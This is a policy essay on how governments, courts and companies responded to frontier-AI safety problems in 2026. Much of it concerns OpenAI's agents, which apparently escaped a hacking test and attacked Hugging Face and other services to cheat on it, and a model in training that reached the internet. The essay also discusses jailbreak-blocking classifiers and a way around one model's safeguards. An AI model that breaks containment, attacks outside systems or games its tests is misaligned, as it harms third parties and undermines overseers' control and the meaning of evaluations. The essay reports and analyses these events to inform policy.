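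Critics think it isn't independent at all. When the states approved the deal, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. A year later, *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the deal, counted only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who didn't also sit on the company's board. To overrule the company, the other nine would have to vote against a board they belong to. The two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had worked at the government's testing institute. The nonprofit appointed Christiano six weeks before its deadline for adding a second independent director.

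The memorandum requires the company to supply whatever staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final say on how much that is. The scorecard overstates this when it says the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly. If the committee is short of staff, the board has the means to fix that but may not want to.

The agreement also lets the nonprofit's board give up the special class of stock that the nonprofit's control depends on. California would get notice, which would allow Bonta or his successor to go to court, but the memorandum doesn't require the state's consent.

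California also wanted to keep OpenAI in the state, which may have given its attorney general a reason not to press the company too hard. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters there, and the memorandum's opening pages mention jobs and tax revenue several times. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

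### Has anyone enforced the terms?

If OpenAI breaks the agreement, Attorney General Bonta can take the company to San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fines, but a judge could order OpenAI to keep its promises. If OpenAI gave Bonta inaccurate information, he could also argue that his approval no longer stands. But the states had most of their leverage before they approved the deal. Investors have since relied on the restructuring, so it would now be very hard to undo.

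Neither side can end the memorandum alone, so it should outlast the officials who negotiated it, though a later attorney general can still choose not to enforce it. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. There is no public sign that he did.

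The attack on Hugging Face in July was a better test. It happened during an internal experiment, and the memorandum mentions the committee's power to halt releases, but not experiments. However, the committee also oversees safety practices in model development and can require other measures there. Bonta could have asked a court whether the nonprofit had neglected that duty.

Instead, he sued both the nonprofit and the company in November under the unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The memorandum provides that it does not affect other litigation, so signing it gave OpenAI no protection. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in early November that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the attack. As far as is publicly known, neither state has asked a court to enforce the 2025 terms.

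The terms also don't seem to have given California much information, although they promised "timely information" and quarterly meetings. The California Attorney General's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint, it refused to give details of every incident.

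### A faster route through the courts

State attorneys general responded to the attack more quickly than any legislature could have. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, a group of attorneys general from other states told the company to preserve its records on the safety of its tests. Alabama issued a subpoena later in August, and Bonta filed his lawsuit less than four months after the disclosure.

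The suit could also lead a court to force a safety method on an unwilling developer, which California's legislators have never managed to do. If a judge finds that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, the judge can order the company to change how it tests. In the model at the start, this would raise *r*, but only for the company that lost.

The fines matter much less. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by the nonprofit and one by the company, the fines would total $400,000. A court might instead count misleading statements by the number of people who saw them, which would make the total far larger.

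But a lawsuit that is filed quickly can still take years to resolve. Californian local governments sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, in a case that eventually rested on public nuisance, and the manufacturers settled in 2019. The case against OpenAI may go faster, but no court has ruled on it yet. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is a fair complaint about this kind of enforcement, because a court order may bind one developer while its competitors carry on as before.

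### Product liability

States and private citizens have also sued over harm to people who use chatbots. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and 42 attorneys general served the company with a joint subpoena (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Florida's ten claims include negligence and strict liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). At least eight more states sued in October.

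In an earlier private case, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The company stopped open-ended chats for minors in November 2025 and agreed to settle in January 2026. The suit needed no official's permission and helped to change the product in about a year, although legislators and regulators were also pressing the company.

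By October 2026 Character.AI was in bankruptcy, where more than 20 states were trying to protect children's data and private conversations from whoever bought its assets (WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). Bankruptcy weakens liability in general, because a company can't pay more than it has. The model in the discussion of the FRONTIER Act has a one per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is $100 billion in expected harm. If its developer is worth $1 trillion, the developer's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives it a reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk would justify on prevention.

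Courts also usually require an injured person who can show what caused the injury. This works well for frequent, small-scale harm but badly for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Insurers

In principle, insurers could make up for some of this. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more, just as fire insurers ask for sprinklers. It can do this without new legislation, and since most business policies last a year, it can change its terms quickly.

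So far, insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. The clauses mainly affect businesses that use AI, which may then ask their suppliers for safer models, but they require nothing of developers. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover and test the customer's system first, but there isn't enough cover for the largest developers. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits.

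The law doesn't require AI developers to carry insurance, so a rich one can go without it. American nuclear plants must be insured because Congress required it in 1957. For insurers to have the same influence over AI companies, legislators will probably have to make insurance compulsory, which again faces the problem of gridlock.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a company on its own initiative for unfair or deceptive practices. It began looking into AI developers in the summer of 2026, and in mid-October it ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also wanted marketing material and planned to question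 top executives. The commission hasn't announced a case against either company.

The request for marketing material suggests that deceptive advertising is one likely charge. The FTC can pursue a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have, but a company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of deception. The commission can also call a practice unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. It would have to stretch that test to cover a dangerous experiment that injured no consumers. Under its general powers, the commission usually can't fine a company until the company violates an order the commission has already obtained.

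Even an order may not last. In December 2024 the FTC finalised an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled it, saying it burdened innovation. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now also sits on the White House's AI task force, which according to Engadget seems more interested in promoting the industry than in regulating it.

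### The government as a customer

A government can also refuse to buy from a company that won't accept its terms. This requires only an official with a budget and can happen in days. In early 2026, the Pentagon used this power to weaken a developer's safeguards.

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked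 the measures against it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

Anthropic kept its limits, and the contract was worth less than 2 per cent of its annual revenue at the time. A developer that depended more on the government might have given in. People who want to rely on companies' goodwill usually worry about competition, but a government can also lower *v*, the chance that a developer adopts a safeguard voluntarily, by punishing developers that do.

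The same power could promote safety if agencies bought only from developers that passed an independent audit. It still wouldn't affect a developer that doesn't want government customers, or one that keeps a dangerous model for internal use.

### Does this weaken the case from gridlock?

Existing legal powers avoid gridlock because one official, such as a state attorney general, can use them alone, whereas a bill has to get through every committee. If each of 50 attorneys general had an independent 5 per cent chance of suing after a serious incident, there would be about a 92 per cent chance that at least one would sue. Their decisions aren't really independent, since they copy one another and often sue together, but the general point fits what happened in 2026, when Congress passed no frontier safety law and dozens of states investigated or sued OpenAI.

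Some parts of government can therefore act against a frontier developer even when Congress is gridlocked. The sceptic's prediction about binding rules is better supported, because most of these powers apply after something has gone wrong and leave other developers guessing what a court would require of them. The OpenAI agreement did set terms in advance, but only because the company began as a charity and needed approval for a deal. Google, Meta and Anthropic have no charitable parent for a state to supervise.

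Much of the difficulty now lies in how officials use their discretion. Bonta could choose which of OpenAI's promises to enforce, the FTC could cancel its own order, and the Pentagon could punish a company for a safeguard. Bonta doesn't seem to think existing law is enough. In September, while he was investigating OpenAI, he joined attorneys general from both parties in asking Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

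## The 2026 AI agent incidents and what they changed

Most of the lawsuits and subpoenas over OpenAI's agents followed an accident in which nobody is known to have died. Many safety advocates had hoped that a warning shot like this would move governments to act, but Soares argued in 2022 that it probably wouldn't. The months since July 2026 have been the best test so far of his argument.

Soares saw the COVID-19 pandemic as a test of how governments would handle AI. In early 2021, he advised effective altruists to do everything they could to improve government policy on dangerous biology. If governments couldn't agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, he reasoned, they wouldn't agree to restrain AI. Gain-of-function research has few defenders, and governments often fund it, so they could stop much of it by withdrawing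 the money. AI companies are far richer, and the danger from AI is harder to explain. By 2022, he thought advocates had achieved almost nothing on gain-of-function research, even though it was the easier problem.

Another forum writer thought a scare might make things worse. Good AI policy depends on getting many separate decisions right, and a scare mainly changes how afraid people are. The countries that were already most careful might adopt the strictest rules, or a government might ban private development and then build the dangerous system itself.

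### Replies to Soares

The pandemic is only one case, and governments have acted forcefully in others. Readers of Soares's post mentioned the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of the Y2K bug, the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and the tracking of asteroids. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. By 1959, the annual budget of America's National Science Foundation had tripled.

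A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to perform better than they ever have. This is a good answer if governments must solve something as difficult as alignment, but a weaker one if they only need to order outside audits or keep half-trained models off the internet, tasks no harder than fixing the Y2K bug.

Other readers thought Soares had given up too early. One pointed out that activists normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years, and that the law letting Medicare negotiate drug prices followed an eight-year, $100 million campaign. Policy has also since changed on gain-of-function research, the example Soares used. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until they had a stricter policy. Both sides can cite the order, because it restricted funding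 but came five years after the pandemic began, and a later president can cancel it.

One forecaster put rough odds on each step needed for a warning shot to prevent a catastrophe. He gave a 75 per cent chance that a warning shot occurs, 50 per cent that safety advocates have a good plan ready, 35 per cent that they have the influence to carry it out, and 5 per cent that the plan is enough. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.7 per cent, or about 0.9 per cent if the first step is now certain. On these numbers, preparation matters most, but according to *Preparing for a warning shot*, almost nobody is preparing.

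A different commenter came closest to describing what happened in 2026. He imagined that a warning shot might leave policy unchanged but persuade the leading AI companies to slow down.

### What happened in July

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems and that it had reported the attack to the police (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. During a test of hacking ability, the agents had left their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. No human told them to. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named, were also attacked.

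Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, also during cybersecurity tests. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

Many experts called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. But the writer Gwern had argued earlier that whether an incident is a warning shot is a matter of interpretation, and that some people will see only a minor bug where others see a warning. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes two incidents from earlier in 2026 that drew much less attention. An attacker had used Claude and ChatGPT in a series of attacks on the Mexican government, and on 1 July researchers reported what may be the first ransomware operation that AI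 carried out from start to finish.

People who agreed that the July attack was alarming drew opposite lessons from it. Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack, because American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, therefore argued for open models without such restrictions (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead. Within about a week, Nvidia had launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open models as security tools, which Platformer regarded mostly as lobbying (*A big week for AI denialism*, 2026). These reactions support the forum writer's worry that people can be scared and still not know which policy to choose.

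### Binding and voluntary responses

The main responses by early December were:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Binding? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Only if they become law | Both in committee |
| July to August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | No | Ended |
| August | Anthropic pauses some of its riskier training | No | Ended after several weeks |
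| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for the industry to slow down | No | OpenAI has resumed training |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | No | Ended on 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Release still on hold in mid-November |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | No | First deadlines at the end of December |
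| October | A White House task force tells companies to report incidents | In name, but with no penalty | No known enforcement |
| October | The Federal Trade Commission demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | No case announced |
| 6 November | The European Commission sends both companies more questions | Yes, they must answer | No fine or order |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | If the state wins | No ruling |
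| 19 November | House members form an AI safety caucus | No | 29 founding members and co-chairs |

The binding measures already in force require companies to provide information. None has yet made a developer change how it trains a model, although the California lawsuit could. Every pause in the table was a company's own decision.

### How much the pauses restrained

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research work that let them execute code or reach the internet through tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

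The company said it was slowing down because of both the attack and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. The slowdown therefore can't be attributed to the accident alone.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered all training and testing with tools. Automated systems now look for unauthorised behaviour and alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. This is a substantial alignment tax, and no law required OpenAI to do the monitoring.

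The second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training got onto the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access. OpenAI didn't announce until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so for three weeks the public couldn't tell whether the pause was still on.

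Outsiders also have trouble checking the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every one that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total and covered only part of its work. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 15 per cent in 25 days, so even a complete halt of that length would have delayed progress only slightly. A developer can pause for a few weeks to repair its systems, but it could lose its place in the market if it paused long enough to solve a research problem.

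Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* explains why a company might refuse to stop for longer on its own. The most safety-conscious developer would fall behind and lose its influence over the others, and its failure would discourage anyone else from trying. The blog suggests instead that each company promise to slow down if all its competitors agree, even if this risks an antitrust lawsuit. Amodei's appeal in September also depended on other companies and governments joining in.

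GPT-6.1 Astra may be a better sign of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned product release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) still cited Astra as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI can reverse that decision whenever it likes, as it could with the pauses.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump on 29 September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was then considering whether to give it legal force.

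Two months later the accord had produced a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that officials and companies agreed on 3 December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter.
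- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

There was no public sign of a completed audit by early December. A company can miss one of these dates without breaking the law, though doing so may embarrass it in front of a president who has taken a personal interest.

The accord leaves open who will make sure the auditors are competent. Desai (2026) raises this question in *Schellman CEO*. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from strict requirements, but her concern is still valid, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one.

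It is also hard to know how much of the accord resulted from the July attack. The week before OpenAI's admission, according to Kahn and Forlini, Bloomberg reported that the White House was already reviewing a proposal for the industry to regulate itself, modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers.

### Bills that might miss the next attack

Congress responded to the July attack quickly, but so far only with proposals. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Developers that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

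However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies only to systems a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a structured test and one of the models involved was unreleased.

A later bill has a similar gap. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November with a Republican colleague. Developers would have to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, and could normally release them only after following its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would give the agency strong power over releases, but an agent that escaped during development would do so before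 the agency had seen the model.

Safety advocates had warned that if politicians didn't understand loss of control, they would respond to an accident by regulating hacking. Both bills partly fit that prediction, though the FRONTIER Act's rules on incident reports come closer to addressing loss of control.

The new House caucus may help members understand the difference. According to Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), the caucus will develop legislation and arrange briefings after serious incidents. It can't compel a company to attend these briefings. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. Smalley considers this notable in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) because the White House firmly opposes AI regulation.

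### Was Soares right?

Soares predicted that governments would do little that matters after a warning shot. In the 19 weeks between OpenAI's admission and early December, Congress imposed no new duties on frontier developers, and the White House chose a voluntary accord and a reporting mandate without a penalty. His prediction has held up so far on binding rules.

Whether 19 weeks is long enough depends on the comparison. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the 11 September attacks, but took almost ten months after Sputnik to pass the law that created NASA. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and some plan hearings on how AI companies disclose incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. If the new Congress also passes nothing binding, Soares's case will be much stronger. The accord will be easier to judge once its January deadline has passed.

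His argument was less accurate about how governments react in general. He saw officials keep funding the dangerous research after the pandemic, but after July 2026, state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission all began asking OpenAI questions within a few months. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it followed other warnings, such as Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April. On this view, the warnings together may lead to regulation.

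The American government had also shown in June that it could restrain a developer within days. It imposed temporary export controls on Mythos and its more restricted public version, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI said officials had also asked it to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on 9 July.

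These actions are evidence that governments can move quickly, but they also show that hurried restrictions can miss risks. Sol was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, and delaying its public release did not make OpenAI's internal tests safer. According to Platformer, the administration had also forced American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities, which made it harder for Hugging Face to defend itself.

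### Why companies acted first

After the July attack, the companies themselves were the quickest to restrain training. The simplest explanation is that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were frightened by what their models had done and wanted to prevent worse. Saunders offers some support for this in *AIPolitics 25*. On 20 July, a day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed earlier containment failures that nobody outside the company had discovered. With that bigger admission so close, though, OpenAI may already have expected scrutiny.

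Conscience also doesn't explain the timing very well. Saunders quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI didn't announce a comparable pause after those incidents. The new factor in July was an outside victim that had gone to the police and the press.

This suggests that fear of liability contributed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* offers a pessimistic reading in which OpenAI confessed because investigators were likely to find out anyway. A company that expects lawsuits also has good reason to show that it stopped and repaired its systems. But the September pause is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI had contained the incident and no victim had exposed it.

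Security probably motivates developers more than either side of the policy debate tends to assume. An agent that can leave a test environment might also damage its developer's systems, and one that cheats on a test makes the result useless. Developers may also lose customers. One cybersecurity researcher asked Kahn and Forlini why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again.

Companies may also hope that voluntary restraint will make legislators less eager to write binding rules, and the accord could serve that purpose even if some signatories are sincere. A harsher interpretation is that companies use alarming incidents to advertise how powerful their models are. An article in Lawfare argues that OpenAI turned a real crisis into publicity, though it doesn't suggest that the company staged the attack. Publicity doesn't explain the pauses well, since OpenAI said its new precautions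 had caused great cost and delay to its research.

These motives overlap and can't be told apart from public evidence. They matter to the case for technical work because they lead to different estimates of *v*, the chance that a developer adopts a safety method without being forced to. If companies mainly want to avoid lawsuits and protect their own systems, they will pay for methods that contain today's agents, but they will have much less reason to pay for a method against a danger that appears only in more capable models, because it has not yet harmed anyone who could sue.

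## Three safety methods that companies adopted or shelved

What developers have done with finished safety methods, like how they respond to accidents, can help predict how they will treat safety research. Nearly every AI company now trains its chatbots on human feedback. Several screen for questions about biological weapons. OpenAI built a watermark for ChatGPT's text but held it back. Adoption was a mild problem for human feedback and a severe one for watermarking, mostly because the methods differ in who pays for them and who benefits.

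### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. At that stage it only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes how developers turn such a model into an assistant. They begin by training it on examples of instructions and good responses. This teaches the model how to respond, but not which of two responses is better. For that they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

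1. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those rankings.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Researchers including Paul Christiano published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, partly because it is very hard to write down exactly what people want from an AI. OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent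 when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

The extra training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took less than 2 per cent of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. It improved the product so much for so little computing that companies didn't need a legal requirement to adopt it. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT in 2022, and its competitors use versions of it too.

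But RLHF mainly fixes faults that people can see. A rater notices when an answer ignores the question, but may miss a confident falsehood or a flaw in a long program, so the training can teach a model to please raters instead of being right. RLHF also helped make chatbots a commercial success, which drew more money into the AI race, so it is a good example for people who think alignment research brings the danger closer.

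### Classifiers that block weapons questions

A developer can also add a safeguard outside the model. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution, and uses language models to generate many examples of each kind. It then trains classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, on those examples. The classifiers check the user's prompts and the model's answers, and can stop an answer partway through. They are mainly meant to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer questions it should refuse.

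In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

Most customers don't benefit from the classifiers, but they share the cost of the extra computing, and the classifiers occasionally block an innocent question, such as one from a biology teacher. Anthropic activated them in May 2025 because its Responsible Scaling Policy called for stronger safeguards once a model might help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop the classifiers and describes the costs as reasonable.

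Researchers then made the method work with much less computing. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) checks every exchange with a very simple test of the model's internal activity, and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. It refuses 0.05 per cent of queries from real users, and Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1 per cent. The company also built an automated system to attack its own biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced in October that this system had met the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme, although Anthropic assessed the results itself.

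Anthropic wrote in February that some other companies had built similar classifiers for biological weapons, and OpenAI introduced a comparable two-stage monitor in July 2025. But a classifier runs on the developer's computers, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifier, so this method does little to make open models safer.

The alignment tax can also rise again as models become more capable. In late November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, the company was waiting for its misuse classifiers to improve. A safeguard that adds 1 per cent to computing costs becomes expensive if a company must delay a product until the safeguard works.

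### The watermark OpenAI held back

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers can't see. A language model picks each word from several plausible candidates. In one simple scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favours words from one half. An unwatermarked 200-word passage will contain about 100 words from the favoured halves. If a detector with the key finds 130, the odds of that happening by chance are roughly one in 90,000.

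OpenAI hasn't published the details of its own version, but according to TechSpot, it also works by slightly adjusting how ChatGPT chooses words. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal revealed that the tool had been ready for about a year. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* reported that OpenAI's internal documents described the tool as 99.9 per cent effective, and it didn't noticeably harm the writing.

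OpenAI had surveyed people about the idea in April 2023. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the Journal's account of the results. People around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. But 69 per cent of ChatGPT users thought it would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

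OpenAI gave other reasons for waiting. Someone can defeat the watermark by asking a different AI model to reword the text (Search Engine Journal). The company also worried about people who use ChatGPT for legitimate help with writing in English as a second language (Economy Middle East). False accusations are another serious concern. If the detector wrongly flagged one honest essay in a thousand, a university system that checked 100,000 honest essays would falsely accuse about 100 students. The published figure doesn't measure how often such mistakes would happen.

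These are fair objections, so money doesn't explain the whole decision. But the survey result is a particularly clear case of an alignment tax that depends on competitors. Users said they would use ChatGPT less if they could get unmarked text elsewhere, not that they would give up chatbots. Willison concluded that a watermark is ineffective while other good models lack one, and that it puts any company that adopts it at a disadvantage.

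Google did adopt a text watermark, SynthID-Text, which runs a small tournament among candidate words in which a secret key determines the winner of each round. Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2024 that it had tested the system on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, and that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. This is good evidence that a watermark needn't make the writing worse. But the test didn't address OpenAI's worry, which was about users who know that a teacher or employer can check their text. Google also risked less at first, because it offered its public detector only to selected testers.

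### What the marking laws require

California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, applies to providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden markings in the images, video and audio their systems create, and offer a free tool for detecting them. The law doesn't cover text, so OpenAI could comply without marking ChatGPT's essays.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can read and detect. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The marking need only be as effective and robust as is technically feasible, taking costs into account. A company could therefore argue that no text watermark survives determined rewording, so it should be allowed to do something weaker.

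It is too early to judge whether the European duty has changed what companies do with text, because the deadline for older systems passed only in early December. The many signatures on the EU's labelling code show that the signatories intend to comply, but not that they have a working watermark. Companies began labelling images before the laws applied. Google was already watermarking them, and by 2024 OpenAI was attaching records of origin to DALL-E 3 images. Few people object to hidden labels on images, but students who hand in essays written by ChatGPT have a strong reason to object to watermarked text.

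### Why a useful method can still be a bad deal for a company

Suppose a safety method costs a developer $20 million a year, of which $4 million is computing and staff and $16 million is sales lost to rivals that don't use it. The method saves the developer $5 million in lawsuits and bad publicity, and spares everyone else $60 million in harm. The public would be better off with the method, but the developer would lose $15 million a year by adopting it.

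The developer would adopt the method if skipping it carried an expected fine of more than $15 million. It would also adopt the method if a rule required every rival to do the same, because customers would have nowhere else to go. The cost would then fall to $4 million, leaving the developer $1 million ahead. But if an open model outside the rule still attracted a quarter of the customers who would have left without the rule, the cost would be $8 million, and the developer would again have a reason to avoid the method.

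Researchers can also reduce the cost of running a safety method, as they did with Anthropic's classifiers. This favours technical work, since cheaper methods raise *v*, the chance of voluntary adoption, without legislation. It wouldn't have saved OpenAI's watermark, which already cost little to run but was commercially unattractive because it worked and users knew it did.

Companies also benefit from safety methods in ways other than avoiding lawsuits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which published safety methods spread because good practices attract staff, customers and favourable coverage. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He claims that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.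 One critic, in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the tactic but suspected that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job. Recruitment probably helps safety methods spread, but it works only for practices that candidates know and care about, and only on companies that compete for the same people.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

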